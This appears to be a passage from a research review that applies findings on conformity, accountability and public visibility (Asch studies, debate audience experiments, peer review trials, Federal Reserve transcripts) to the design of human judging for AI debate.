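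Writing an answer down first reduced errors sharply, even on the erasable pad, which nobody else would read. The unsigned sheet worked as well as the signed one, perhaps because students suspected someone might see it. A platform could easily copy this by recording each judge's verdict before revealing anyone else's. But the procedure encourages people to keep their first answer whether or not it is right. Students' first answers about the lines were nearly always right, whereas a judge's first impression of a debate may well be wrong.

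Students were easier to influence when they were less certain. They made an average of 2.60 errors when judging the lines from memory and 2.20 with the lines in view. Those who began with the memory trials also made more errors over the whole session than those who began with the lines in view (5.71 against 4.12), perhaps because giving way once made it easier to give way again. If judges behave similarly, those who start with a very hard debate may defer more for the rest of the session.

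### What privacy changes across many studies

Bond and Smith's *Culture and Conformity* (1996) combined 133 experiments that used Asch's task, with 4,627 participants from 17 countries. On average, people gave the majority's wrong answer on 29% of the relevant trials, and the effect of the group was large, at 0.92 standard deviations. On that scale, the gap between Deutsch and Gerard's face-to-face and anonymous groups is only about 0.15 standard deviations. Deutsch and Gerard report the gap as highly significant, but a difference that small is hard to establish with 26 people.

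Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was generally higher in countries whose cultures value the group over the individual. It can also depend on whether people know each other. Bond and Smith describe a repetition of Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with Japanese students who were strangers to one another. It found less conformity than the American original and some signs of deliberate disagreement. Another study in Japan found much more conformity among friends than among strangers. This matters for experiments like that of Michael and colleagues, where most of the judges belonged to one debate team.

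Bond and Smith expected less conformity when the majority would not learn the participant's answer, but found no significant difference. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) re-examined 125 experiments and reached much the same result. When participants sat in booths and faced a majority of three, the average effect was 0.99 standard deviations for both public and private answers.

The 125 experiments are weak evidence on whether audiences matter. Only 15 used private answers, and in most of those the experimenter still saw the answers. Experiments that differ in privacy also differ in other ways, so randomly assigning people to answer publicly or privately gives better evidence. Bond describes a 1985 experiment that did this with 203 female students judging colours. Raising the majority from one person to four had a greater effect on public answers than on private ones. This result fits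 what Sowden and colleagues call compliance, meaning going along with others only in public.

These results suggest that keeping a judge's verdict private removes only part of the influence of other people's verdicts. The simplest remedy is to hide colleagues' verdicts until the judge has decided.

### Paying people to be right

Asch's participants lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so a judge with money at stake might resist the group more. Franzen and Mader tested this in 2021 with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each participant sat with five confederates, answered fifth, and judged ten sets of lines. The confederates answered wrongly on six of them. Everyone received 20 Swiss francs, and a randomly chosen half also earned one franc for each correct answer. On those six sets, participants averaged 1.97 wrong answers (33%) without the bonus and 1.47 (25%) with it.

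The bonus probably worked mostly on people who saw the right answer but went along with the group for appearances, since money can't help someone who is sincerely mistaken. It may also have made people look more carefully. The remaining 25% could include people who believed the group and people for whom fitting in was worth more than a franc. Franzen and Mader did not have anyone answer in private, so they could not separate these two groups.

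Money may increase conformity on hard questions. In a 1996 experiment that Franzen and Mader review, Baron, Vandello and Brunsman asked 90 people to identify suspects alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. Some could win $20 for being among the most accurate. The chance of winning cut conformity by about half, to 15%, on the easy version of the task but increased it on the hard version. A later online experiment showed 391 people the most popular answer to a trivia question and paid them up to $3 for a correct answer. Higher pay made them choose the popular answer more often.

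Other experiments conflict, and several were small. In one study, conformity disappeared under individual rewards, but only ten people were in that condition. Still, the difference between easy and hard tasks plausibly arises because people who want to be right trust their own judgment when the answer is obvious and look for help when it isn't. AI debate is for questions that the judge can't answer easily, so an accuracy bonus could make judges rely more on colleagues' verdicts if they can see them. That would be reasonable if the colleagues had judged independently, but much less so if they had copied one another.

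Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five political questions after the confederates had answered. When the confederates said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Nobody asked the participants again in private, so the result may reflect compliance, real persuasion or a lack of any firm opinion. However, *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* cites an experiment by Levitan and Verhulst in which people's political attitudes changed when they met a unanimously opposed group, and the change persisted afterwards.

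The participants in Bern were also mostly young, with an average age of 22.6. FORRT's *Conformity*, an open textbook chapter, lists the reliance on students and on a single task as limits of Asch's work. The political questions address only the reliance on a single task.

### Having to justify a judgment

A judge who works alone has no majority to follow but may still expect to have to justify their judgment to someone. This expectation is called accountability, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock made it a subject of research in the 1980s. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, his theory assumes that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. One way to do this is to agree with them, which works only if the judge knows what they think.

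Suppose two AI systems debate whether a clinical trial shows that a drug works, and the judge will have to explain the verdict to a supervisor. If the supervisor has already praised the drug, the judge can save effort by ruling that it works. If the supervisor has given no opinion, the judge has to be ready for objections from either side, such as "Why did you ignore the patients who dropped out?", and the best way to prepare is to read both cases critically. But if the judge told the supervisor after the first round that the drug works, the judge now has a position to defend and may read the later rounds mainly for reasons to keep it.

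Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger tested these three predictions in a 1989 experiment. People wrote down their thoughts on controversial issues, either anonymously or expecting to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they didn't know. Some wrote before stating a position and others afterwards. People who knew the audience's politics and had not yet committed themselves shifted their views towards the audience's. Those who didn't know the audience's politics thought in more complex ways and paid more attention to opposing considerations. People who had already stated a position spent their effort defending it.

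Accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the details. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed these effects in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They conclude that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who has a legitimate interest in how they reached their judgment. The same announcement can do harm if judges hear it after they have settled on a verdict.

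Accountability can make people think more without judging better. In another experiment from 1989, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from relevant and irrelevant facts. Irrelevant facts generally weaken the influence of relevant ones, and accountability strengthened this effect because accountable people tried to use everything. Debate transcripts can also contain a lot of irrelevant material. Liu and colleagues changed verdicts with jargon and padding, and a judge who feels obliged to account for every paragraph might be more easily swayed by them than one who skims.

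#### Answering for the method or the result

An employer can hold a judge accountable for the process (how the judge reached the verdict) or the outcome (whether the verdict was right). Process accountability might encourage people to revise their views, partly because they can change sides and still have a good explanation, whereas someone who must answer for the outcome needs the side they have already backed to win. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter about evaluating employees, reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of process accountability but argues that this research has blind spots.

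Choosing between outcome and process accountability is harder in AI debate. Researchers can mix questions with known answers among the real ones and score judges on them, which is a useful form of outcome accountability. When nobody knows the answer, judges can usually be scored only on whether they agree with a supervisor or other judges, which gives them a reason to predict those people's opinions. Process accountability avoids this problem if the reviewer assesses the judge's reasons regardless of which side won. However, judges may learn to write explanations that please the reviewer, and they can write a neat explanation for a wrong verdict.

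Many experiments on accountability use students who will justify themselves once to a stranger. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) recruited account managers, researchers and creative staff from advertising agencies and put them in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could make them favour information that was acceptable to the people they answered to at work, and it did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information. These professionals knew from years of experience what their clients and bosses liked. A rater who has worked for one company for a year has probably also learned what the company likes, from guidelines and rejected work, even if no manager has ever named a preferred answer.

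Supervisors can also both ask for reasons and offer a reward. *The social context of accountability*, a study of people who rate others' job performance, separates the two by having some raters expect feedback on their justifications and others a reward. AI debate experiments could do the same. A judge who expects only a bonus has a reason to give the right answer but not to prepare an explanation, so the two kinds of accountability may affect verdicts differently.

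### Taking back a public verdict

Deutsch and Gerard's signed sheets helped people keep a correct answer, but commitment is a problem when the first answer is wrong and better evidence arrives. *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one’s stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) studied what people gain and lose by "backing down", its term for changing position in response to contrary evidence.

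They first examined 84 entrepreneurs who presented their businesses to investors. Only 20 backed down when the investors challenged them. The reported odds ratio of 5.87 implies that about 11 of those 20 reached the final, compared with 11 of the 64 who stood firm. Entrepreneurs who can recognise a good objection may also have better businesses, so these figures don't show that backing down impressed the investors.

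In an experiment with 311 online participants, John and colleagues described an entrepreneur whose profit forecast had left out labour costs, and varied only whether he corrected it. When he did, participants rated him as more intelligent (5.13 against 3.97 on a seven-point scale) but less confident (4.50 against 5.65), and were more willing to send him to the next round. In a further experiment, 72.9% of people choosing an engineer preferred a candidate who had backed down in a debate, compared with 48.9% of those choosing a motivational speaker.

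How readers judged a change of mind also depended on the kind of question. John and colleagues described a person who changed position on whether capital punishment deters crime. When they presented this as a question of fact and the contrary evidence was a research study, readers thought that person had better judgment than someone who didn't change position. When they presented it as a matter of opinion and the contrary evidence was only another person's view, readers thought the person who didn't change had better judgment. A judge can therefore expect some credit for revising a verdict in a factual debate, but may look weak for doing so in a debate about values.

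In another of the experiments, 198 participants correctly predicted that backing down would make them look more intelligent and less confident. John and colleagues suggest that people still refuse to back down because admitting an error is embarrassing, which fits Goffman's account of face.

Their direct test of that explanation is weaker than it first appears. They asked 816 people why an indigenous community in Chile had refused money for its land, showed them a quotation that contradicted their answer, and let them change it. Participants expected either one person or twenty people to evaluate their decision, and they received a bonus for looking either confident or sensible. Among those expecting one evaluator, 56.3% changed their answer, compared with 50.6% of those expecting twenty. The unadjusted difference is 5.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 13 if the groups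 were equal in size.

John and colleagues report a significant effect (*p* = .022), but their model lets the effect of privacy vary with the type of bonus. The coefficients are 0.463 for privacy and −0.463 for the interaction. If they coded the conditions as zeros and ones, as is usual, these cancel under one type of bonus, so privacy made a difference only under the other. One quotation is also weak evidence about a whole community, so it isn't clear that participants who changed their answers were more accurate. Even the "private" group expected an observer, so the experiment provides little evidence about a judge whose revision nobody sees.

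Some readers may also hesitate to rely on the experiments by John and colleagues because Francesca Gino is one of the four authors. Amabile and Kaplan (2022), in *Report of Inquiry Committee Concerning Allegations against Dr. Francesca Gino*, examined four allegations of research misconduct for Harvard Business School. The allegations concerned other papers, and Gino has denied wrongdoing. The Many Co-Authors project asks Gino's collaborators where the data for each joint study came from and publishes their answers without checking them. John and colleagues put their data online, so other researchers can repeat the analysis, but an independent replication of the last experiment would be more useful.

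Judges who report a probability after every round, as Michael and colleagues' judges did, can revise in small steps, which may be less embarrassing than switching sides. But their estimates also form a visible record that they may want to keep consistent. A researcher could test which effect is larger by showing the running estimates to observers in half the debates and hiding them in the rest.

### Being watched without being questioned

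An audience may affect judges even if it has no opinion and asks for no explanation. In a 1983 meta-analysis, Charles Bond and Linda Titus combined 241 studies of the mere presence of others, with nearly 24,000 participants. The results fit the pattern for easy and hard tasks that Hamilton and Lind describe, but the presence of others typically explained only 0.3% to 3% of the variance in performance, which corresponds to an effect of about 0.1 to 0.35 standard deviations. This is far smaller than the effect of Asch's unanimous majority. Mere presence doesn't favor either answer, so it would add errors in both directions unless tired or distracted judges rely on the same shortcut, such as trusting the more fluent debater.

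### How closely these conditions match a paid judge

The largest difference from Asch's experiment is that a debate judge always has an ally, because one AI system argues for each answer. Bond notes that conformity can more or less disappear when the majority isn't unanimous. A judge who disagrees with three colleagues can point to a debater who agrees and has given reasons. In consultancy, the consultant argues for only one answer, so a judge who rejects it may have no support. An experiment could test whether having an ally reduces conformity by telling judges the same false majority verdict in both procedures.

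Judges also receive arguments, which Asch's participants did not, and they usually work at a screen instead of answering aloud in front of a group. But they are much less certain than someone judging the length of a line. That should make them more open to informational influence and, as the verdict rule in the previous section implies, more likely to change their verdict to avoid a small loss of face.

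An anonymous online worker who reads one finished transcript doesn't face most of the conditions that produce conformity. The worker sees no other verdicts, has made no earlier commitment and probably doesn't know what the researcher thinks. The accountability experiments predict that the worker will read more carefully if they expect a review, but that expecting only payment will make little difference.

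A long-term rater with a manager is closer to the advertising staff, because the rater may know which answers cause trouble and depends on the manager for further work. Experiments rarely reproduce this dependence, since a student who disappoints an experimenter loses nothing. A judge who questions live debaters and posts a running estimate is closest to the people who had already committed themselves, and this judge's likely error is defending an early opinion for too long.

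## Televised debates, peer review and committees: evaluating arguments in public

Few of the laboratory experiments gave people two sides of an argument to weigh. Outside the laboratory, voters watch candidates debate in front of cheering crowds, scientists review each other's papers, and central bankers argue about interest rates. These settings can be public because the people assessing an argument see how others react to it, or because others see their verdict. Research on televised debates is mostly about other people's reactions, and research on peer review is mostly about visible verdicts. Only a visible verdict can produce an audience effect in the strict sense, but a judge of AI debate could face both situations, for example on a panel whose members comment as they read.

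### Cheers, boos and one-liners

*Social Influence on Political Judgments* (Fein, Goethals and Kugler, 2007) reports four experiments on US presidential debates. In the first two, participants watched either an intact debate or a version edited to remove the candidates' one-liners or the audience's reaction to them. In a famous line from a 1984 debate, Ronald Reagan promised not to exploit the "youth and inexperience" of his opponent, Walter Mondale. According to *Reading Between the Lines*, an On the Media radio interview about this research, students who heard the laughter and applause thought Reagan had won by four to one. When the researchers kept Reagan's line but cut the audience's reaction, Mondale won by a wide margin.

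*Candidate Performance and Observable Audience Response* (2018) points out that Fein and colleagues did not separate applause from laughter, or either of them from the moderator's reaction. It also reports a study in which 34 people in West Texas turned dials to rate the candidates during the first Clinton–Trump debate of 2016. Applause and cheering were associated with greater liking for the speaker, but laughter was not. The study did not manipulate the applause, so a good answer may have caused both the applause and the liking.

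For their fourth experiment, Fein and colleagues planted people among students watching the last debate of the 1992 campaign. In one room the planted viewers cheered for Bill Clinton and booed George H. W. Bush, in another they did the opposite, and a third room had no planted viewers. According to Scienceline's *Televised Debates* (2017), students in the room without planted viewers rated Clinton's performance 23 points higher than Bush's. Clinton's lead was 51 points in the pro-Clinton room and 6 points in the pro-Bush room. Fein told the magazine that even the researchers, who knew about the planted viewers, left their rooms with different ideas of how the debate had gone.

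Clinton led in all three rooms, so the crowd changed the size of the lead but not the winner. A similar crowd could easily change the winner of a closer debate.

Crowd noise is a poor guide to what an audience thinks. The sociologist Steven Clayman studied the 1988 debates and found that hissing and booing often followed applause for Bush within seconds. Clayman told Scienceline that people boo partly to show that not everyone agrees with the applause, and that they are more willing to make noise when their neighbours agree with them. The loudest reactions therefore come from people who feel strongly and sit near others who share their view. Fein told the Columbia Journalism Review that such noise can make an audience seem much more united than it is, and that candidates start playing to the crowd. An AI debater that could see onlookers' reactions would have the same reason to play to them.

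### A line showing what others think

In their third experiment, Fein and colleagues used a graph instead of a crowd to influence viewers. They gave 94 students dials to record their opinions while watching parts of a 1984 Reagan–Mondale debate, and showed them a moving line that supposedly tracked their group's average. The researchers had programmed the line to favour one candidate. On the Media reports that the students' ratings followed the false line about two seconds later. The pro-Reagan line nearly tripled the likelihood that students said they would have voted for Reagan, and the pro-Mondale line nearly doubled the likelihood that they said they would have voted for Mondale. Most students denied that the line had influenced them.

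Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011), in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, saw several weaknesses in this experiment. The students watched excerpts of an old debate, couldn't vote for either candidate, and had to use dials themselves, which drew attention to the line. Davis and colleagues therefore tested a similar line, which British broadcasters call "the worm", on a live debate. On 29 April 2010, 150 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, watched the last of that year's three British election debates. The researchers randomly assigned 75 to each of two lecture theatres and told everyone that the study was about memory.

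Davis sat in an office and moved a line up and down to suit what the candidates were saying. Software then produced two biased versions of it. In one theatre, the line rose 25% more steeply and fell 25% less steeply whenever Gordon Brown, the prime minister, was speaking, and did the reverse for the other candidates. The other theatre's line favoured Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader, in the same way. Neither version favoured David Cameron, the Conservative leader.

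| Who won the debate? | Line favoured Brown | Line favoured Clegg |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 47% | 9% |
| Clegg | 35% | 79% |
| Cameron | 13% | 4% |

The share naming Brown differed by 38 percentage points between the theatres, and the share naming Clegg by 44. Liu and colleagues moved verdicts by only 8.6 points when they reworded one side's arguments, though their task was very different. The day after the debate, Davis and colleagues asked 61 other students who had watched it to name the winner in a secret ballot, and their answers were much more evenly divided among the three men. This suggests that the line had hurt Cameron in both theatres, but these students had chosen where and how to watch, so they are not a perfect control group.

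Each version of the line was shown in only one theatre, where students could hear each other. If a few people in one room laughed at Brown early on, they may have influenced everyone else there. The statistical tests treat the 150 students as independent, so they overstate the precision of the results. Still, an accidental difference between two rooms is unlikely to explain shifts this large in the predicted direction.

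The influence was probably informational, since the students wrote their answers on paper and had no reason to please the anonymous "undecided voters" behind the line. The line's bias predicted the verdicts even of the 65 students who said they disagreed with it, and it still had an effect after Davis and colleagues allowed for which candidate each student thought the line had favoured. A judge who sees colleagues' reactions therefore can't be relied on to discount them, even when the judge thinks they are wrong. Students' earlier preferences predicted their verdicts better than the line did.

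The students' preferences for prime minister changed too. The share with no preference fell from just over a third before the debate to 10% afterwards, and most of the undecided moved towards the leader the line favoured. These students may really have changed their minds, but Davis and colleagues had to reveal the deception straight away, so they couldn't see whether the change lasted until the election a week later.

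Viewers would have been unwise to rely much on such a line even if it had been genuine, because broadcasters typically base it on 20 to 30 people. If the electorate is evenly split, more than a third of random samples of 30 voters will divide at least 18 to 12. Colleagues' verdicts in AI debate might be better evidence, because trained judges may know more and a platform could record their views independently. But the same experiments suggest that people follow such a signal without checking how good it is.

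Disapproval may influence people more than approval does. Davis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people watched clips from a German television talent contest with a false line showing audience opinion. A negative line lowered their ratings of the performances, but a positive line did not raise ratings above those given by people who saw a neutral line. In AI debate, one colleague's visible scorn for a debater might therefore lower a judge's rating of that debater more than another colleague's praise would raise it.

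Schechner reports in *When Your Political Opinion Isn't Yours Alone* that Dan Schill, who ran focus groups for CNN, objected to the early laboratory studies, arguing that real voters have far more at stake than students in an artificial experiment. Davis and colleagues partly answered this by using a live debate before a real election. But nobody paid the students to be right about who had won, a question with no factual answer. A judge who has to find the correct answer may respond differently.

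Kugler and Goethals (2008), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Debating*, found that expectations set by news accounts before a debate also changed how viewers rated the candidates. Viewers who enjoy thinking hard were influenced by accounts that explained why an apparent weakness might help a candidate, but not by bare predictions of success. Viewers who don't enjoy it showed the opposite pattern. Hiding colleagues' reactions from the judge during an AI debate would therefore not remove the influence of anything the judge had heard beforehand, such as a briefing that praised one of the models.

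### Project Debater and the audience vote

On 11 February 2019, IBM held a public debate in San Francisco between Project Debater, an AI system it had built for competitive debating, and Harish Natarajan, a champion human debater. Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschools, and Natarajan argued against. The audience voted before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
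| For subsidies | 79% | 62% |
| Against | 13% | 30% |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% |

The side that gained more support won. Natarajan gained 17 points and won, although most of the audience still agreed with Project Debater. Debating societies have long used such votes. *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot* (Mitchell, 2015) describes the paper ballots that measured shifts in opinion at student-led debates in the early 20th century.

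Such a vote measures persuasion, not accuracy. Whether governments should subsidise preschools depends partly on values, so nobody can mark the audience's answers right or wrong. Even on a factual question, the rule could reward the wrong side. If 79% of an audience begins with the right answer and only 62% still believes it afterwards, the debater who defended the false answer wins.

The side that starts out more popular also has less room to gain. Project Debater could have gained at most 21 points, because 79% of the audience already agreed with it, whereas Natarajan could have gained 87. The totals don't show who changed their vote. At least 17% of the audience must have left the "for" side, but many more may have done so while others joined it. A supporter of one side can also falsely claim to be undecided at the start and then vote for that side at the end. People in a hall also hear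 the applause around them, which Fein and colleagues showed to be influential.

IBM also collected ratings of individual speeches, which avoid the problem of the starting point but don't measure whether a speaker's claims are true. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 of these speeches to test AI judges. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was "a good opening speech for supporting the topic", so a speech with false premises could score well. Strong AI judges in the same study scored speeches by GPT-4.1, a newer language model, above those of human experts. This result doesn't show whether better speeches help listeners reach true conclusions.

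### Signing a review

Peer reviewers advise a journal on whether to publish a paper, traditionally without the author learning who they are. A journal that asks randomly chosen reviewers to sign their reviews comes close to the audience experiment defined at the start of this report, because the signing and anonymous reviewers assess the same kind of paper but differ in who will know their names. The anonymous reviewers still have one observer, the editor, who knows who they are and may decide whether to use them again.

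The medical journal BMJ ran one such trial in early 1998. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers. One of the two, chosen at random, had to agree to be identified to the authors. Editors who didn't know which review was which then rated both from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether the reviewer discussed the paper's methods, made constructive comments and backed them up.

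In a later BMJ trial, all the reviewers signed their reviews for the authors, but the journal told a random half that their review might also appear on its website. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) analysed 471 papers. Between the two BMJ trials, a British psychiatry journal ran its own trial of signing, randomising 408 reviews by people who had agreed in advance to take part. The literature review *The academic impact of Open Science* lists this trial among the studies where signing improved quality.

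| More visible v less visible | First BMJ trial | Psychiatry journal | Later BMJ trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Authors learn the name | Authors learn the name | The public may read the signed review |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.09 v 3.06 | 3.35 v 3.14 | 3.40 v 3.36 |
| Did not recommend rejection | 56% v 51% | 82% v 67% | 62% v 57% |
| Time spent | No significant difference | 2.05 v 1.65 hours | 182 v 157 minutes |

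Review quality hardly changed at the BMJ. At the psychiatry journal, signing raised it by 0.21 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.39), a statistically significant increase but about half of the 0.4 points the editors considered important. Signing also made reviews there more courteous (4.51 against 4.27 out of 5), though nearly all were polite. Reviewers at the psychiatry journal took about 24 minutes longer when they signed, and those at the BMJ took about 25 minutes longer when they knew the public might read their reviews.

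In all three trials, the more visible reviewers recommended rejection less often, but the difference is clear only at the psychiatry journal. In the first BMJ trial it was 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −9 to 19, which is consistent with no effect or a large one. Weighting the two trials of signing by their precision gives a combined difference of about 12 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 20. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because some of the psychiatry reviewers wrote several reviews and the journals offered slightly different options.

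Politeness theory predicts this leniency in people who have to give bad news under their own names. The leniency is more surprising here because the reviewers had a whole report in which to be tactful. The theory suggests that a comment box might protect the verdict from politeness, in which case the psychiatry reviewers could have written kinder reports and rejected just as many papers. Their reports were slightly kinder, but they also rejected fewer papers. One possible reason is that the journal had asked them not to send the editor confidential comments, so they had no private place for blunt criticism.

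The later BMJ trial is a weaker test of verdicts than of reviews, because reviewers gave their recommendation on a questionnaire that the authors never saw. A reviewer could write a gentle public review and privately advise rejection. Reviewers were also already signing their names, so the trial shows the effect of adding readers to an audience they already had. For both reasons, small differences are unsurprising.

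None of the three trials could distinguish leniency from error. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues warn that a review can score highly on their scale and still contain mistakes. They mention another experiment that came closer to measuring accuracy, in which 221 reviewers commented on the same paper. Reviewers who knew the authors would learn their names were no better at detecting errors than anonymous reviewers. Extra time and courtesy may therefore not help a judge of AI debate find the flaw in an argument.

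Fellow reviewers are another possible audience. An earlier BMJ trial revealed each reviewer's name to the other reviewer of the same paper but not to the authors, and the quality of reviews rose slightly. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, covers seven randomised trials of openness, which differ in whether fellow reviewers, authors or the public learn the reviewer's name. Averaging their results wouldn't show which audience matters, and a judge has different things to fear from a colleague than from a losing debater.

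In the first BMJ trial, authors also rated the reviews, before the journal had decided on their papers. They rated reviews that recommended publication 3.20 on average and those that recommended rejection 2.65, while editors rated the two groups almost equally. If a company let debaters, or the people who built them, rate its judges, the ratings would probably show the same bias. Judges who wanted good ratings would then have a reason to rule for whoever rated them.

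### Who agrees to be seen

Visibility also affects who takes part. In the first BMJ trial, 35% of the reviewers who would have to reveal their names declined the invitation, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. The journal replaced those who declined, so the reviewers who signed may have differed from those who stayed anonymous.

Naming reviewers can change the rejection rate without changing anyone's verdict, because some people may decline to review. In a hypothetical example, 77 of 100 invited people review anonymously, and 37 of them (48%) recommend rejection. If naming reviewers drives away 12 of the 77, including 9 who would have recommended rejection, then 28 of the remaining 65 (43%) recommend it, a fall of five percentage points. The rate could instead rise if the most lenient reviewers left.

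The psychiatry journal avoided this problem within its trial because its reviewers agreed to take part before anyone knew which reviews they would sign. Both groups returned about the same proportion of reviews. The trial's fall in rejections is therefore better evidence that signing changes verdicts. But 34 reviewers refused to join and 43 never replied, so the result applies only to people who were willing to sign. The journal separately rated 57 reviews by those who had refused, and these reviews averaged only 2.78 for quality. If such reviewers leave, average quality may rise without anyone working harder.

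The later BMJ trial had an even more selected group. Of 1,039 reviewers approached, 55% declined before learning whether the public might read their own review, and many of those who gave a reason said they were too busy. That figure therefore can't measure how many people publication deters. But reviewers who strongly disliked the idea of publication may have excluded themselves before the comparison began. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans acknowledge that publication might have affected reviewers in general more than it affected these volunteers.

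Observational data are harder still to interpret. *The academic impact of Open Science* cites an analysis of a publisher that makes signing optional, where signed reviews were on average 15% longer, but people who have written a thorough review may be more willing to sign it. *The present and future of peer review* notes that comparisons between journals with different review practices may be confounded, and that even in randomised trials the participating submissions or journals may not be representative.

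The same selection would happen among judges. A company that publishes its judges' names would lose some applicants, perhaps careless ones, or perhaps people who hold unpopular views or can't risk trouble. Losing the second group could damage a panel even if each remaining judge ruled as before. To measure changes in both who applies and how judges rule, researchers could randomise whether names will be published, telling some judges in the invitation and others only after they have accepted.

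### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, had long taped its meetings to help write the minutes. Most members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, they learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts going back to 1976, and it soon began to publish them with a five-year delay. The members' votes were already public, so only the privacy of their discussions changed, and members couldn't easily avoid the new rules by skipping a meeting.

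In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared discussions before and after the change. They looked for members who voiced disagreement with the interest rate proposed by the chairman, Alan Greenspan, regardless of how those members later voted. Members were less likely to voice disagreement once they knew that outsiders would read their words. One member, Thomas Hoenig, complained that the tape had a chilling effect and that more people were reading prepared statements.

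However, Greenspan's reputation also grew during the 1990s, and the economy became calmer. Either change could have reduced disagreement even without publication. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat addressed this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) by comparing newer members with more experienced ones. Newer members still have reputations to build, so publication should affect them most, whereas a calmer economy should affect all members more equally.

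They used software that infers the topics of a statement from words that tend to occur together. After 1993, newer members covered more topics and used more figures when they discussed the state of the economy, relative to experienced colleagues, which suggests that they prepared more. When they discussed what to do about interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth and kept closer to Greenspan's themes. Publication thus seems to have made them both better prepared and more conformist.

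Hansen and colleagues weighed these effects against each other by measuring influence, meaning whether a member's topics later appeared in colleagues' statements. Newcomers became more influential, so the researchers think the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. This is the best evidence here that visibility improved a group's deliberation. However, greater influence does not establish greater accuracy, since colleagues can pick up a mistaken idea, and nobody can say which interest rate would have been right at each meeting.

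When observed, the committee members and the peer reviewers both seem to have done more work. Both also became less willing to oppose someone, with reviewers recommending fewer rejections and committee members voicing less disagreement with the chairman. Accountability research would predict the extra effort, but it also predicts that people conform mainly when they know what their audience wants. Reviewers know that authors want acceptance, and committee members knew which rate Greenspan preferred. If a judge of AI debate doesn't know what their supervisor prefers, observation might make them prepare more without making them conform as much.

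Even the prospect of being read five years later seems to have changed what these officials said, perhaps because people whose careers depend on their reputations think that far ahead. An online worker paid for one debate would probably care less about a transcript released after five years, while a named expert who judged a debate about vaccines might care a great deal.

### Conceding an argument online

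Most of these settings make it awkward to change sides, but ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, tries to make it respectable. A user posts an opinion with reasons, and others argue against it. If a comment changes the user's view, even partly, the user awards it a "delta" (Δ) and explains why. Everyone can see the award, and the forum keeps a public count of each commenter's deltas.

In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues compared comments that earned a delta with similar comments under the same original post that didn't. Successful comments tended to use different words from the original post, which may mean that they brought in new points, and they contained more hedges such as "it could be the case". Concessions were more common when the two users had some back-and-forth, but rare when the exchange was very long. In a long dispute, each side has publicly defended its position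 several times, so conceding may mean losing more face. Another possible explanation is that users in long disputes were stubborn from the start.

Later work gives a more complicated picture of tone. *The language of opinion change on social media under the lens of communicative action* (2022), by Monti, Aiello and colleagues, analysed more than 46,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from the forum. Comments that conveyed knowledge, similarity or trust were the most likely to earn a delta, but open conflict could also help, especially in reply to a hostile comment. *Responses to an opponent's nonverbal behavior in a televised debate* found something similar in an experiment with a staged debate between mayoral candidates. It showed 412 people a candidate who visibly disparaged his opponent's speech, and varied how politely the opponent replied. The opponent seemed more expert and of better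 character when the reply was more direct and less polite.

If judges of AI debate react in the same way, a debater might win by hedging when the judge is the one who has to give up an opinion, and by being blunt when its opponent has been rude, though neither makes its answer more likely to be true. But the person who rules on an argument on ChangeMyView has already taken a side in public, whereas a judge of AI debate usually starts without a public position and acquires one only by posting estimates or verdicts during the debate.

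The forum's users are a highly selected group. Its rules require them to be open to changing their minds, so people who would never concede in public have little reason to post. The awards also don't record silent changes of mind, and a user may give a delta out of courtesy to someone who has spent an hour writing a reply. Asking users in confidence soon after each exchange would help show how often both happen.

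## Experiments on politeness and face towards machines

Human judges may see no need to be courteous to an AI debater, since no person spent time writing its reply. If so, the debaters would hardly count as an audience. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people are polite to computers. The first experiments found that they are, but a larger replication did not.

### Rating a computer to its face

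People assess someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them than when a third party does. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether the same is true with computers. In their first study, 30 people worked with a text-based computer and then rated its performance on that computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave more positive and more uniform ratings. A second study of 30 people found the same with computers that spoke.

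Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, used the original scripts to repeat the text-based experiment. A computer taught participants 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and then tested them. It told everyone that they had answered 8 of the 12 questions correctly and praised its own teaching, so the polite response was obvious. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room.

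This design resembles an audience experiment because the computer performs identically for everyone and only the recipient of the rating changes. Answering on the same computer is like giving a verdict to a live debater, and answering in the next room is like judging a finished transcript.

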